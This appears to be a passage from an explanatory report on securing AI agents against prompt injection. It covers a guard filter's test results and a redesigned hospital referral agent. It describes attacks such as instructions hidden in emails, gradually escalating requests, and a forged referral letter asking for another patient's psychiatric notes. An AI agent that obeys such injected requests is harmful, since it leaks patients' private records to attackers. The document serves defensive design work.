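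Salesforce's A2X Guard filters conversations between a company's systems and agents that act for its customers. Joseph and colleagues describe how a customer's agent might politely ask for a co-signer's phone number, pass on instructions hidden in an email, or gradually widen a request until it breaks a rule. The guard assesses each message using the conversation so far and the company's policies, which are written in plain English. It scores 17 kinds of risk, then passes the message, holds it for a person to review or blocks it. A company can change a rule, such as its refund limit, by editing the policy.

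Salesforce tested the guard on 391 conversations containing 5,212 messages and 1,608 policy violations.

| | A2X Guard | GPT-6 Luna with the same rules |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 75% | 79% |
| Harmless messages flagged | about 2.3% | about 33% |
| Time per message | 68 milliseconds | about 800 milliseconds |

The low false alarm rate is an advantage, because staff would soon ignore a filter that flagged a third of all messages. But the guard missed a quarter of the violations, or about 400. Violations were also far more common in the test than they would be in most businesses. If only 1% of messages broke a rule, about one warning in four would be correct, which is similar to the result for the best of Ghafouri's AI judges.

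The test covered retail, travel, finance and insurance, but not health care. The guard monitors conversations between agents, so it probably wouldn't check text that arrives through a web form, the route used in the published attacks on Agentforce.

### A referral agent, before and after

Suppose a hospital receives 80 referral letters a day and wants an agent to write the replies. In the first version, the agent reads each letter, can search any chart through a service account, and emails its reply to the address in the letter. The second version combines all five kinds of defence.

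| | First version | Redesigned version | What the hospital loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charts | Every patient's, with permission to edit | One patient's per letter, read-only, for ten minutes, without psychiatric notes | Replies that involve a relative's chart or psychiatric care |
| Reading the letter | The same model reads, plans and acts | A model without tools picks the specialty, urgency and question from fixed lists | Answers to unusual questions |
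| Recipient | The address in the letter | The practice's address in a verified directory | Automatic replies to new practices |
| Content | Anything, including links | Plain text | Links to scans or booking pages |
| Sending | Immediate | After a member of staff approves | Replies at night, and staff time |
| Suspicious letters | Handled like any other | A filter sends them to staff | Some harmless letters take longer |

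Suppose an attacker names a real patient in a letter, asks for a second patient's psychiatric notes and gives a false return address. The first version may well send the notes. In the redesigned version, the model that reads the letter can only choose from the lists, the credential doesn't give access to the second patient's chart, and the reply goes to the real practice. All three limits hold even if the filter misses the letter and the clerk approves the reply without reading it.

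The redesign handles a false statement less well. If the letter wrongly says that the patient has stopped taking a blood thinner, the model may choose the wrong question from the list, and the draft may answer that question. A clerk can check the recipient but probably can't judge the medical content, so a clinician has to approve replies that give advice.

The loss of usefulness depends on the letters and on who checks the drafts. If each reply takes staff four minutes to write, the first version saves 320 minutes a day. If the redesigned version can handle 60 of the 80 letters and each draft takes half a minute to check, it saves 210 minutes, about a third less. The loss would be much greater if most letters contained unusual questions, or if a clinician had to check every draft.

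### Whether strict limits defeat the purpose

Some critics say that limits like these remove much of an agent's usefulness. After PipeLeak, Capsule Security made this argument about manual approval, and Microsoft agrees that constant approval takes away the autonomy that makes agents useful. Even supporters of strict designs concede part of this. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers from organisations including IBM, Google and Microsoft, who consider it worthwhile that their designs deliberately prevent agents "from solving arbitrary tasks".

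Controls can also reduce security if they make legitimate work difficult. OpenAI warns that such controls may push employees towards less supervised tools. In a hospital, someone might paste a patient's chart into a public chatbot, and the limits on the approved agent would not prevent this.

The objection is strongest for a general assistant whose owner wants it to handle any task, and weaker for an agent that a hospital buys to answer referral letters, because that agent doesn't need such flexibility. The hospital can also recover some of the lost time by adding practices to the directory and questions to the list as staff see which letters the agent has to leave to them.
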